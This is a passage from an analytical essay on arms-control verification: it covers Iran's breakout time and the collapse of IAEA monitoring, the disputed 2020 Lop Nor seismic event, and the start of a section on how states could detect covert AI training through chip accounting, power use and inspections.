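where $W$ is the enrichment work still to be done and $R$ is the work the state's machines can do in a month. A larger stockpile, or a more highly enriched one, reduces $W$. More or better machines increase $R$. If 12 units of work remain and the machines do one a month, breakout takes a year. If the state then doubles its machines and builds up a stockpile that already contains half the work, breakout takes three months.

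Inspectors who visit the plants can supply all the inputs needed to calculate $T$, without anyone guessing what a leader is thinking. But a government has less usable warning than $T$, because it needs some of that time to notice the breakout and some to respond.

Breakout time does not include building the bomb, which most estimates put at several months to more than a year. Analysts who calculate breakout time also assume that the state would use its known plants and make only one weapon. A short breakout time does not show that a state wants a bomb. Japan could probably break out fairly quickly, but no government is preparing to attack it for that reason.

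### The 2015 agreement as a contingency plan

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. American officials put Iran's breakout time before the agreement at two to three months, and the negotiators aimed to lengthen it to at least a year and keep it there for a decade. Iran had to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100. For 15 years it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons, and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium in the form that centrifuges process.

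Inspectors could visit Natanz daily, and electronic seals and enrichment monitors recorded what happened between visits. The agreement also placed Iran's centrifuge workshops under surveillance for 20 years and its supply of uranium ore concentrate for 25. This surveillance addressed the risk of another secret plant like Fordow, because Iran would have needed secret sources of both uranium and centrifuges to run one.

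Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. If Iran and the IAEA could not settle a dispute over access to an undeclared site within 14 days, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide what Iran must do. Iran then had three days to comply, for a total of 24 days. The commission needed only five votes to decide, so its Western members could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

The agreement also set the response in advance. UN sanctions on Iran would return automatically unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran with their own vetoes, as they could under the Council's normal procedure. This "snapback" would expire with the rest of the UN resolution endorsing the agreement. The expiry clause, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT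 Briefing Book 2026* (2026), set the date at 18 October 2025, ten years after the agreement's adoption.

These delays help explain the one-year target. An access dispute could take 24 days, the complaints procedure about 35 more and the Security Council another 30, for a total of about 89 days. Iran could have finished a two- or three-month breakout in that time. If breakout took a year, other governments would still have had about nine months to let sanctions work or prepare a harsher response.

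Critics thought 24 days was far too long. Ernest Moniz, a physicist and the American energy secretary, replied that traces of uranium would survive any cleaning. His claim was supported in 2019, when inspectors found uranium particles at Turquzabad, a warehouse site in Tehran that Iran had emptied months before. But his argument did not cover work on a bomb's other parts, which may involve no nuclear material.

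The agreement also put less emphasis on Iran's past nuclear work. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, report that the IAEA investigated Iran's covert work from 2002 to 2015, paused while the agreement was in effect, and began a new investigation in 2019. The new investigation followed Israel's theft of Iranian nuclear records from Tehran in 2018. UNSCOM had found in Iraq that monitoring based on a false history can miss sites it should cover. A drawback of reopening the history was that the old sites later became the legal basis for action against Iran.

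Iran kept to the main limits while the United States remained in the agreement. The agreement's hardest test would have come in the early 2030s, when the limits on enrichment were due to end and breakout time would have shrunk again. Supporters expected to negotiate a successor before then, while opponents thought Iran would wait for the limits to expire.

### Military plans alongside the talks

The United States and Israel prepared to attack Iran throughout this period. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2025 that a small Pentagon team had studied Fordow since 2009, when the United States had no weapon that could reliably destroy it. The team helped adapt a 13.6-tonne bomb to do so. The New York Times reported in 2016 that American planners had also prepared a cyberattack on Iran's air defences, communications and power grid in case diplomacy failed. This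 staged readiness cost money but harmed nobody while the plans went unused.

Meanwhile, malware called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked perhaps a thousand centrifuges at Natanz around 2010. Assassins, probably working for Israel, killed several Iranian nuclear scientists.

Supporters of military pressure argue that it made diplomacy possible. In 2012 European governments stopped buying Iranian oil, partly because they feared that Israel would otherwise attack, and the loss of income helped bring Iran to serious talks. The 2007 estimate also attributed the halt in 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq, to international pressure.

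The opposing argument is that threats drove the programme underground and gave Iran reasons to expand it. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in November 2026 that Iran had built underground sites because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). His explanation is self-serving, since Iran also kept Fordow secret. But the effect of the covert attacks is easier to trace. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the weapons work before 2003, and within days Iran's parliament passed a law to restrict inspections. In April 2021 an explosion damaged Natanz, and that week Iran began enriching uranium to 60% for the first time.

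The threat of attack therefore seems to have helped when governments did not carry it out and offered Iran something in return for complying. A threat gives a state a reason to comply only if complying makes it safer. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran two days before the next planned round of American–Iranian talks. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round in Geneva. Defenders of the attacks say Iran was using the talks to gain time while its stockpile grew. Even if they are right, Iranian officials now have less reason to believe that negotiating will protect them.

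### How inspectors lost track

President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in steps. Over the following years it also withdrew inspectors' access, usually after some action against it.

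| Action against Iran | Iran's response | What inspectors lost |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board reports Iran to the Security Council, February 2006 | Stops applying the Additional Protocol | Wider access, until the 2015 agreement restored it |
| American sanctions, and the killing of Fakhrizadeh, November 2020 | Stops applying the protocol again, February 2021 | Undeclared sites and centrifuge workshops |
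| IAEA Board criticises Iran over undeclared sites, June 2022 | Removes 27 cameras | Most of the remaining surveillance under the 2015 agreement |
| Israeli and American strikes, June 2025 | Suspends cooperation by law, July 2025 | The enriched uranium and the bombed plants |
| IAEA Board demands an account of the uranium, November 2025 | Ends an agreement on resuming inspections | Agreed procedures for returning to bombed sites |
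| American and Israeli attack, February 2026 | Limits inspectors to the Bushehr power station | The other undamaged sites |

Iran chose each response and had legal duties throughout, so the sequence does not excuse it. But the sequence suggests that other governments should have considered lost monitoring a likely result of their actions. They sometimes did. Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran* reports that Western governments dropped a planned rebuke in September 2021 after Iran agreed to prolong some monitoring.

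The IAEA lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, which was less dramatic than the later breaks but very damaging. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) states that the agency has had no access since then and cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has. Inspectors could still count the machines at Natanz and Fordow, but not any that Iran had made and stored elsewhere. Breakout time depends partly on the number of centrifuges.

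By May 2025 the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that Iran's breakout time was probably less than a week. Planners had relied on warning time because they could not measure intent. A few days' warning was too short for a staged response, so whether to attack depended once again on judging intent. Israel said it had intelligence that Iran was moving towards a weapon, but American agencies still judged that Iran was not building one.

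### The strikes and the missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations by failing to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Iran replied that it would open another enrichment plant, and declared one at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning, as Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts. Nobody from the IAEA has ever visited the plant. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June and used its large bombs on Fordow and Natanz.

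The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that and estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that, as the strikes began, Iran told the agency it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials and would explain them later. Iran has not said publicly what became of the uranium.

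Britain, France and Germany used the snapback at the end of August 2025, seven weeks before it expired. Over the next 30 days, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, and Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. The European governments judged the agreement insufficient, and UN sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran then treated the agreement as void and formally ended it in November.

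Iran had promised access under the threat of sanctions, and that promise ended partly because the Europeans carried out the threat. But if they had waited past 18 October, the ten-year limit would have expired and they would have lost their best means of pressure. Only an extension could have prevented this. They had offered one, but Iran did not meet their conditions.

Inspectors did return to many undamaged sites that autumn. In February 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) noted that the inspectors did not know what the activity was. The war began the next day, and its opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but the two sides were still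 exchanging fire in November.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The breach concerned uranium traces at the older undeclared sites, not the bombed plants (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Sonia Farrey, speaking for Britain, France, Germany and the United States, said that the IAEA's statute required the referral and that the Board had delayed it for more than a year to give Iran time (Farrey, 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*).

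Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any new measures. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). By September 2026, Iran's opponents had restored UN sanctions, blockaded its ports and bombed it twice, so they had few new penalties to threaten.

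### Why "cannot verify" does not mean "diverted"

In a report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material from peaceful use. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the agency did not know the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. It had lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that inspectors keep of where declared material is, using seals, cameras and visits.

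A refusal to allow inspections is evidence of diversion only if a state that had diverted nothing would be less likely to refuse. Readers can easily overlook this and take Grossi's double negative as an accusation. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial in The Jewish Press, argued that every day of refusal "only confirms that the regime has plenty left to hide".

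Suppose an analyst puts the chance of diversion at 20%. In peacetime, a state that has diverted material might refuse inspectors 90% of the time and an innocent state 10% of the time. A refusal would then raise the estimate to 69%. A state under attack may refuse whatever it has done. If the figures are 99% and 90%, a refusal raises the estimate only to about 22%. The bombing therefore cost the inspectors more than access, because it also took away most of what a refusal could have told them. (These figures are illustrative.)

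American officials made a similar mistake over Iraq when they took obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. The opposite mistake would be to treat the missing uranium as harmless because nobody has shown that Iran moved it. Without inspections, analysts can base their estimates only on older information and satellite observations, and those estimates should become less certain as time passes.

The other evidence is largely inconclusive. The IAEA has said it believes more than 200 kilograms of the 60% uranium remains at one site. In October 2026 Grossi saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. But the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* identifies a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz,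 as a place where Iran might restart its centrifuge work. Even before the war, the agency's May 2025 assessment contained clear evidence of past violations but none of a current illicit programme, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on* pointed out.

Under Iran's safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board may report Iran to the Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted. The Board does not have to show that diversion took place, or even that it is likely. This is sensible, since a state could otherwise escape consequences by locking inspectors out. But a rule that justifies a diplomatic report does not also justify an air strike, for which the probability of diversion matters a great deal.

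The strikes have also made breakout time impossible to calculate, because nobody outside Iran knows how much of the stockpile it can still use, how many centrifuges it has or whether the Isfahan plant ever worked. Before June 2025, Iran could have broken out within days, but inspectors visited its sites almost daily and would probably have noticed. With its three known plants out of action, Iran should now need much longer to break out, which is a gain for Israel and the United States.

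Inspectors may not be able to restore the old record even if Iran readmits them, because some of the uranium may be under rubble or in damaged containers. By the IAEA's measure, one weapon takes about 44 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. If inspectors could account for the stockpile only to within 10%, the uncertainty would be about one weapon's worth of material.

### When inspectors and bombers want the same information

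Iran says inspections have helped attackers choose military targets. The timing of the attacks gives this claim some support. Israel attacked the day after the Board's June 2025 finding, and the 2026 war began the day after the IAEA circulated a report that pointed to Isfahan, described in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said on 19 November 2026 that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

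The timing does not show that inspectors passed on secrets. The United States had studied Fordow for 15 years, and Israel had its own agents in Iran. No public evidence shows that either needed an inspector's help to find the main plants. Still, the IAEA's job is to record where nuclear material is and tell its member states whether it is all there. The United States and Israel are both members and were planning to bomb that material, so the information would have been useful to them whatever the inspectors intended.

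The IAEA replies that access is a legal duty which Iran cannot suspend under any circumstances. Najafi said in September that safe access to the bombed sites was materially impossible, but the Western governments said in a statement of 19 November that no technical obstacle now keeps inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*).

Iran's argument is weaker where nobody has to enter a dangerous or secret site. Since February 2026, it has kept inspectors out of about ten facilities that the 2025 strikes left undamaged. That month, the IAEA also offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran, which would have revealed less than a visit. Iran had just told the agency that the plant had been "subjected to" attack. By November, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, although diplomats believe it is in the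 Isfahan tunnels.

Iran has a better case on the attacks themselves. IAEA member states have resolved that an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter. Grossi cited their resolutions on the day Israel attacked and said that such facilities must never be attacked, but the agency has not met Iran's demand that it condemn the attackers. Other governments will notice that Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the day after Iran declared a new plant. A country in a similar position may decide that declaring a plant is dangerous, which would make future programmes harder to detect.

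The United States has meanwhile sought other sources, offering up to $20 million and possible relocation for information on Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and scientists, according to Hindustan Times' *US offers reward up to $20 million for Iran's nuclear program information*. The American military command for the region publicised the offer on 6 November 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *US Offers $20 Million Reward for Info on Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2026) noted that the announcement did not specify what information would earn the full sum.

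Informants have exposed programmes that inspectors missed, including Biopreparat. But a large reward also attracts people who make up stories, and those stories are harder to check without inspectors. Curveball's false reports about Iraq went unchecked for similar reasons. The offer has also made inspection more difficult. Iran called it "appalling" and suggested that it could tempt IAEA staff to spy for Washington. Grossi replied in a letter that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

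He has proposed that inspectors return through gradual, technical steps. Iran, Russia and China answered on 18 November that inspections could fully resume only after the fighting ended, the threats stopped and Iran received credible guarantees against further attack, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Only the United States and Israel, not the IAEA, can give such guarantees, and Trump had suggested the week before that he did not need a deal with Iran. On 21 November Araghchi called giving up the enriched uranium a "red line". Eight days later Eslami said that the agency could not demand inspections of sites under threat unless it first condemned the strikes.

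## 2020 to 2026: The alleged Chinese nuclear test

The United States says that China secretly exploded a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nor, its nuclear test site in the western region of Xinjiang. The public evidence for this is a tremor too weak for the test-ban monitoring network's data to show what caused it. International inspectors have never had a right to search Lop Nor, whereas the IAEA already knew Iran's main sites well when it lost access to them.

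### The charge and the denial

Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, made the accusation at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026) said China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including the one in June 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He also said China had muffled its explosions, using the underground-cavity method that Albert Latter described during the test-ban talks.

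This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the 1996 test-ban treaty, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China had "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018.

Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. His suspicion was understandable, because President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno referred to that announcement just before he accused China. The timing does not show whether the charge is true, since a government can have a convenient motive for making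 a true accusation.

### What the instruments recorded

On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nor, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) reports that six days later in Geneva he called it a "probable explosion".

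Ten Chinese tests at Lop Nor between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Each unit of magnitude means ten times as much ground movement, so even the weakest of these tests moved the ground about 140 times as much as the 2020 event. The test ban that the United States proposed in 1960 would have covered underground tests only if they exceeded magnitude 4.75.

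In a statement (CTBTO, 2026), Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban treaty organisation, confirmed that its network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far below that level, so Floyd could not say with confidence what had caused them, which a government needs to know when planning a response.

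The 500-tonne threshold does not apply everywhere. Liang cites two experts at an American weapons laboratory who think the network may be able to detect explosions of a few tons at known test sites, where analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of old tests. Proving that such a small explosion was nuclear is still harder than detecting it.

Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) explains that two jolts close together can come from an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity it leaves, or from earthquakes. The German institute SWP's *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) favours the collapse explanation and argues that it strengthens the American case. But a cavity collapses where the explosion happened, and the coordinates Floyd gave for the two events are almost 60 kilometres apart. Errors in locating such weak events might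 explain the gap, but if the errors are that large, the same data cannot show that either event took place inside the test site.

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found that the signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves. This fits an explosion, which pushes outward and produces strong compressional waves, whereas rock sliding in an earthquake usually produces stronger shear waves. But the strength of an earthquake's waves varies with direction, and a single good station may happen to lie where the shear waves are weak. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

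Earthquakes do occur in the area. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, compared a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site with older recordings and found that it looked more like an earthquake than like past nuclear tests. The 2022 event, unlike the one in 2020, was strong enough for such a comparison at many stations.

Estimates of the explosion's size also depend on the analyst's assumptions. Yeaw estimated about 10 tons for a nuclear explosion in close contact with hard rock, or about 5 tons of conventional explosive. SWP argues that if China muffled the explosion, the true yield was in the hundreds of tons, too large for the non-nuclear experiments that the treaty permits. This reasoning is circular, because the larger yield follows only if there was a muffled explosion. Without that assumption, a few tons of conventional explosive could account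 for the signal.

*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study by Rodgers and Bermudez for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compared commercial satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant change. This is only slight evidence against the charge, because a test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or in a tunnel without leaving anything visible from above.

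### Looking for a familiar waveform

In March 2026 the seismologist Ivan Kitov searched the network's data again with a more sensitive method, waveform cross-correlation. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, explains that the standard detector compares the signal's average strength over a short time with its average over a longer time, and reports an arrival when the ratio jumps. This works for any kind of event, but it ignores the shape of the wave and so misses signals that barely rise above the background noise.

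Cross-correlation searches for a particular shape. Two events at nearly the same place send waves through the same rock to the same station, so their recordings tend to look alike even if one is much weaker. The analyst takes the recording of a known event as a template, slides it along the new data and calculates how well the two match at each moment. In its usual form, the score is

$$c(t)=\frac{\sum_i m_i\,x_{t+i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2\,\sum_i x_{t+i}^2}},$$

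where $m_i$ are the successive readings in the template and $x_{t+i}$ are the readings in the new data from time $t$ onwards. A perfect match scores 1. Random noise scores close to 0, because its positive and negative products mostly cancel. Kitov notes that the method can find a signal in artificial noise ten times as strong, although real background noise is less convenient, especially in a region with many earthquakes.

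He chose 76 templates from more than 5,000 events that the network's analysts had catalogued in and around the region since 2003, and used them to search the data from 21 to 23 June 2020. He set the cut-off low enough to allow about one detection a minute at each station, so most detections could not have been real events. The computer then kept only groups of detections at different stations whose arrival times fitted a single source to within two seconds. The Air Force's 1949 search for Soviet fallout used the same two-stage approach.

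The search found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Only one of the 30 was already in the network's reviewed catalogue. It had a magnitude of 3.87 and occurred 80 minutes after the alleged test, well away from Lop Nor. Kitov rules it out as the alleged test. Most of the others were in places known for earthquakes or industrial activity. Twenty fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which Kitov takes as a hint of mining. He does not give a time zone. If the times are in universal time, as is normal in seismology, they run from 2 p.m. to 11 p.m. in Beijing, which fits a mine's working day less well.

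Kitov identified none of the events as a nuclear test, and no analyst has reviewed the computer's results. He does not say whether any of the events matches the two that Floyd reported. The templates date from 2003 or later, and China's last acknowledged test was in 1996, so none of them is a recording of a known Chinese test. The search was therefore best at finding earthquakes and mine blasts similar to those in the templates.

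It is mainly useful for showing how common faint events are. If the events had been evenly spread, thirty in three days over roughly 580,000 square kilometres would mean about one a week within 50 kilometres of any given point. They were unevenly spread, so the true rate near the test site may be much lower. Even so, a faint tremor near Lop Nor is a much less striking coincidence than it first appears.

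### Why nobody can inspect the site

The test-ban treaty's consultation and on-site inspection procedures cannot be used until the treaty enters into force, so the treaty organisation cannot send inspectors to Lop Nor.

China could still invite inspectors, but the best evidence, radioactive xenon and argon, would have decayed long before DiNanno spoke. Longer-lived debris might remain in the rock, but the seismic data do not locate the event precisely enough for a team to know where to drill. If nothing were found, American officials could reasonably reply that the inspectors had looked in the wrong place.

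### How prior beliefs decide the reading

Two hypothetical analysts accept NORSAR's findings. One is sceptical of the American charge, while the other trusts the intelligence that American officials say they have. For illustration, we assume that an explosion of either kind is four times as likely as an earthquake to produce the pattern recorded at Makanchi.

| Cause | Sceptic, before the signal | Sceptic, after | Believer, before the signal | Believer, after |
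|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 90% | 69% | 40% | 14% |
| Ordinary explosion | 8% | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| Nuclear test | 2% | 6% | 40% | 57% |

The signal has raised both analysts' estimates of the probability of a nuclear test, but they still disagree about as much as before. Because the signal doesn't distinguish a nuclear explosion from a conventional one, the sceptic still thinks a conventional explosion is four times as likely as a nuclear one, and the believer still thinks it is half as likely. Yeaw argued that the signal came from a single blast, unlike a typical mining explosion. If he is right, that is evidence against a mining explosion, but not against a single conventional charge at a military site.

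Christopher Ford, a senior State Department arms control official at the time of the alleged test, makes the best public case for the believer's starting point. In *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, Ford (2026) cites a June 2020 State Department report in which officials raised concerns about excavation at Lop Nor, the use of chambers designed to contain explosions, and frequent interruptions in data from monitoring stations in China. Officials had drafted the report before the tremor on 22 June, so their suspicions predated it. Ford adds that the report had a classified annex, and that DiNanno's reference to preparations for larger tests must also rest on intelligence.

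Outsiders cannot check that intelligence, and Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the government had any beyond the seismic readings. The visible activity at Lop Nor is weaker evidence than it seems. SWP notes similar construction at the American and Russian test sites, and all three countries could be preparing permitted experiments. The Polish institute PISM (2026) noted in February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge. After Iraq, many governments will want more evidence than Washington's word. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear forces at the Carnegie Endowment, nevertheless takes the charge seriously.

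If China does not answer the allegations openly, its silence should change the estimated likelihood that it tested very little, as with Iran's refusal of inspectors in wartime. China is secretive about its nuclear forces in general, and it declined the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the Nevada test site. SWP therefore goes too far in also proposing that such silence would give strong grounds to conclude that China tested.

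### A chemical explosion and quiet talks

On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada. The agency said it wanted to improve the detection of muffled explosions like the one it accuses China of conducting (NNSA, 2026). Researchers measured ground movement, low-pitched sound and electromagnetic signals, and released tracer substances to study how gases escape. The blast used 16 tons of explosives and was the second in a series planned to last for years, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News.

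The data may help analysts to interpret the 2020 signal, but they cannot establish what it was, because the rock in Nevada differs from the rock at Lop Nor. A similar difference had already led American experts to misjudge Soviet tests. The experiment also shows why outsiders find such events hard to judge, since a nuclear power has just set off a sizeable underground explosion at its old test site for a permitted purpose. The United States announced it the same day, which is an easy way to prevent a false alarm.

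American officials have meanwhile been talking to China in private. The Wall Street Journal reported on 24 September that the two sides had met on the sidelines of meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, according to Interfax's *WSJ узнала о тайных консультациях США и КНР*. The Americans pressed China to respond to the charge. Kommersant's *WSJ* reports that they also proposed radiation sensors, seismic instruments and advance notice of missile launches, and that another round of talks is due in October.

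In early October, Scripps News reported that the two governments had also discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites. One source said that Chinese officials had raised the idea first. The talks were informal and covered laboratories more than test sites. Former American officials suspected that China might only want a better atmosphere before a summit. Even if they are right, Washington risks little by accepting visits, as long as it does not treat a visit to a laboratory as evidence about Lop Nor.

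The proposal for both kinds of sensor makes sense. The ratio of four used above would apply if the wave pattern appeared at a given station in 80% of explosions and 20% of earthquakes. If three stations in different directions all recorded it independently, the ratio would rise to 64. The sceptic would then put the chance of some kind of explosion at about 88%, but the chance of a nuclear test at only about 18%. Radiation sensors would be needed to tell a nuclear test from other explosions. Seismic stations close to Lop Nor also require Chinese consent. According to Newsday, Yeaw complained in February that China had refused to allow them as near as the United States does in Nevada.

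### Whether to match a suspected test

By early October 2026 the United States was not known to have carried out a nuclear test since Trump's announcement. In February an American official said that "equal basis" meant responding to the standard set by China or Russia, and that the president would decide on timing, according to an AFP report carried by GPS Daily. American law allows the United States to resume testing if another state tests, so the finding against China could also serve as a legal justification for doing so.

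American military leaders made readiness to resume banned tests a condition of the 1963 treaty, but a return to underground testing would now be slow. SWP puts the preparation time at six to ten months for a basic test with few instruments, 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented test, and up to five years for tests to develop a new weapon. These figures come from a directive issued by President Clinton. The United States has not carried out a nuclear test since 1992, so it is unclear whether they are realistic.

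Ford supports small American tests. He argues that weapons designers can learn from even very small explosions, and that the United States is holding itself back while its rivals learn. A response might also deter further violations, and DiNanno quoted Iklé's 1961 article to the conference on this point.

But a response deters only if it leaves the violator worse off, and renewed testing might benefit China. The United States has conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and China 45, so Chinese designers would probably learn more from each new one. SWP sees no urgent problem with American weapons that requires an underground explosion, since computer models and experiments without a chain reaction already provide the necessary knowledge. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, expects an American test to lead other nuclear powers to test in turn.

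The action threshold for American testing depends on how much the United States would gain, on balance, from matching a real Chinese test. If the net benefit is large, a moderate probability that China tested might be enough to justify a response in kind, but if it is zero or less, even proof would not be. Ford and SWP both take the charge seriously but reach opposite recommendations because they disagree about what American tests would achieve, so better evidence about June 2020 would not resolve their disagreement.

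Improving sensors first is the better course on present evidence. Better sensors would be useful whether the charge is true or false, and improving them does not give other countries a reason to test. The drawback is delay, during which China may continue to learn from small tests. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which found that explosions below 100 tons could be useful for safety tests and for developing simple low-yield weapons, while larger ones up to a kiloton could help improve designs. Delay would therefore matter more if China moved on to the tests in the hundreds of tons that DiNanno described. Some of those would be close to the size the existing network can identify, unless China muffled them.

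Rodgers and Bermudez suggest visits to the Chinese, Russian and American test sites and a shared definition of a nuclear test. If the Trump administration insists on testing, they would prefer an agreement that permits small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, under open monitoring. This would match the limit to what the network can identify, much as the American proposal of 1960 did, but it would also legalise the kind of test that China is accused of hiding.

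The existing network also needs support. SWP reported in August 2026 that the United States had not yet paid its contribution for the year. In 2025, the United States was the only country to vote against the UN General Assembly committee's resolution on the test-ban treaty.

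## 2023 to 2026: Finding a secret AI training programme

Analysts who suspected a Chinese nuclear test knew where China's test site was and what signals to look for. But training an AI system causes no tremor and releases no telltale gas. From the outside, a data centre training a powerful new model looks much like one running an old model for customers.

But training takes a lot of equipment. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, and the largest training runs use thousands of specialised chips for months. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity, nearly all of which leaves the building as heat. A secret programme would therefore need chips, power, cooling, a building and engineers who know how to run training on that scale.

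### Secret training breaks no treaty

A covert training programme is large-scale AI development that a state hides from other states, or that it continues in breach of a future agreement. No treaty now forbids or limits such training, so a company or an army can lawfully train a model without telling foreign governments. A government that discovers a rival's secret project therefore learns something about the rival's abilities, but it has not found a treaty violation. It also has no declaration from the rival to compare with what it sees.

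*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a hidden data centre and undeclared work in a known one. A state that ran a secret project inside a known data centre would not need to hide a building. Satellite images of the site would show nothing wrong, as they did with the Soviet institutes that made biological weapons.

| Route | What foreign states can use today | What an agreement could add |
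|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Company reports, sales estimates and customs records | Declarations of every chip and inspectors in the factories |
| Satellite and infrared images | Their own and commercial satellites | A list of declared sites to compare with the images |
| Power use | Visible power lines and substations | Electricity companies' records |
| Money and procurement | Public tenders, company registers and court cases | A duty to report large purchases of chips |
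| People | Spies, defectors and intercepted messages | Protected whistleblowing and interviews with staff |
| Inspection | Visits by invitation | Resident inspectors, monitoring devices and challenge inspections |

### From chips made to chips unaccounted for

Advanced AI chips are fairly easy to count where they are made because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, that only three firms produce the fast memory they need, and that only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. An investigator can start with these firms' output and trace the chips to their buyers.

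The paper does this with data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

| Step | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI chips worldwide | 20.2 million |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million |
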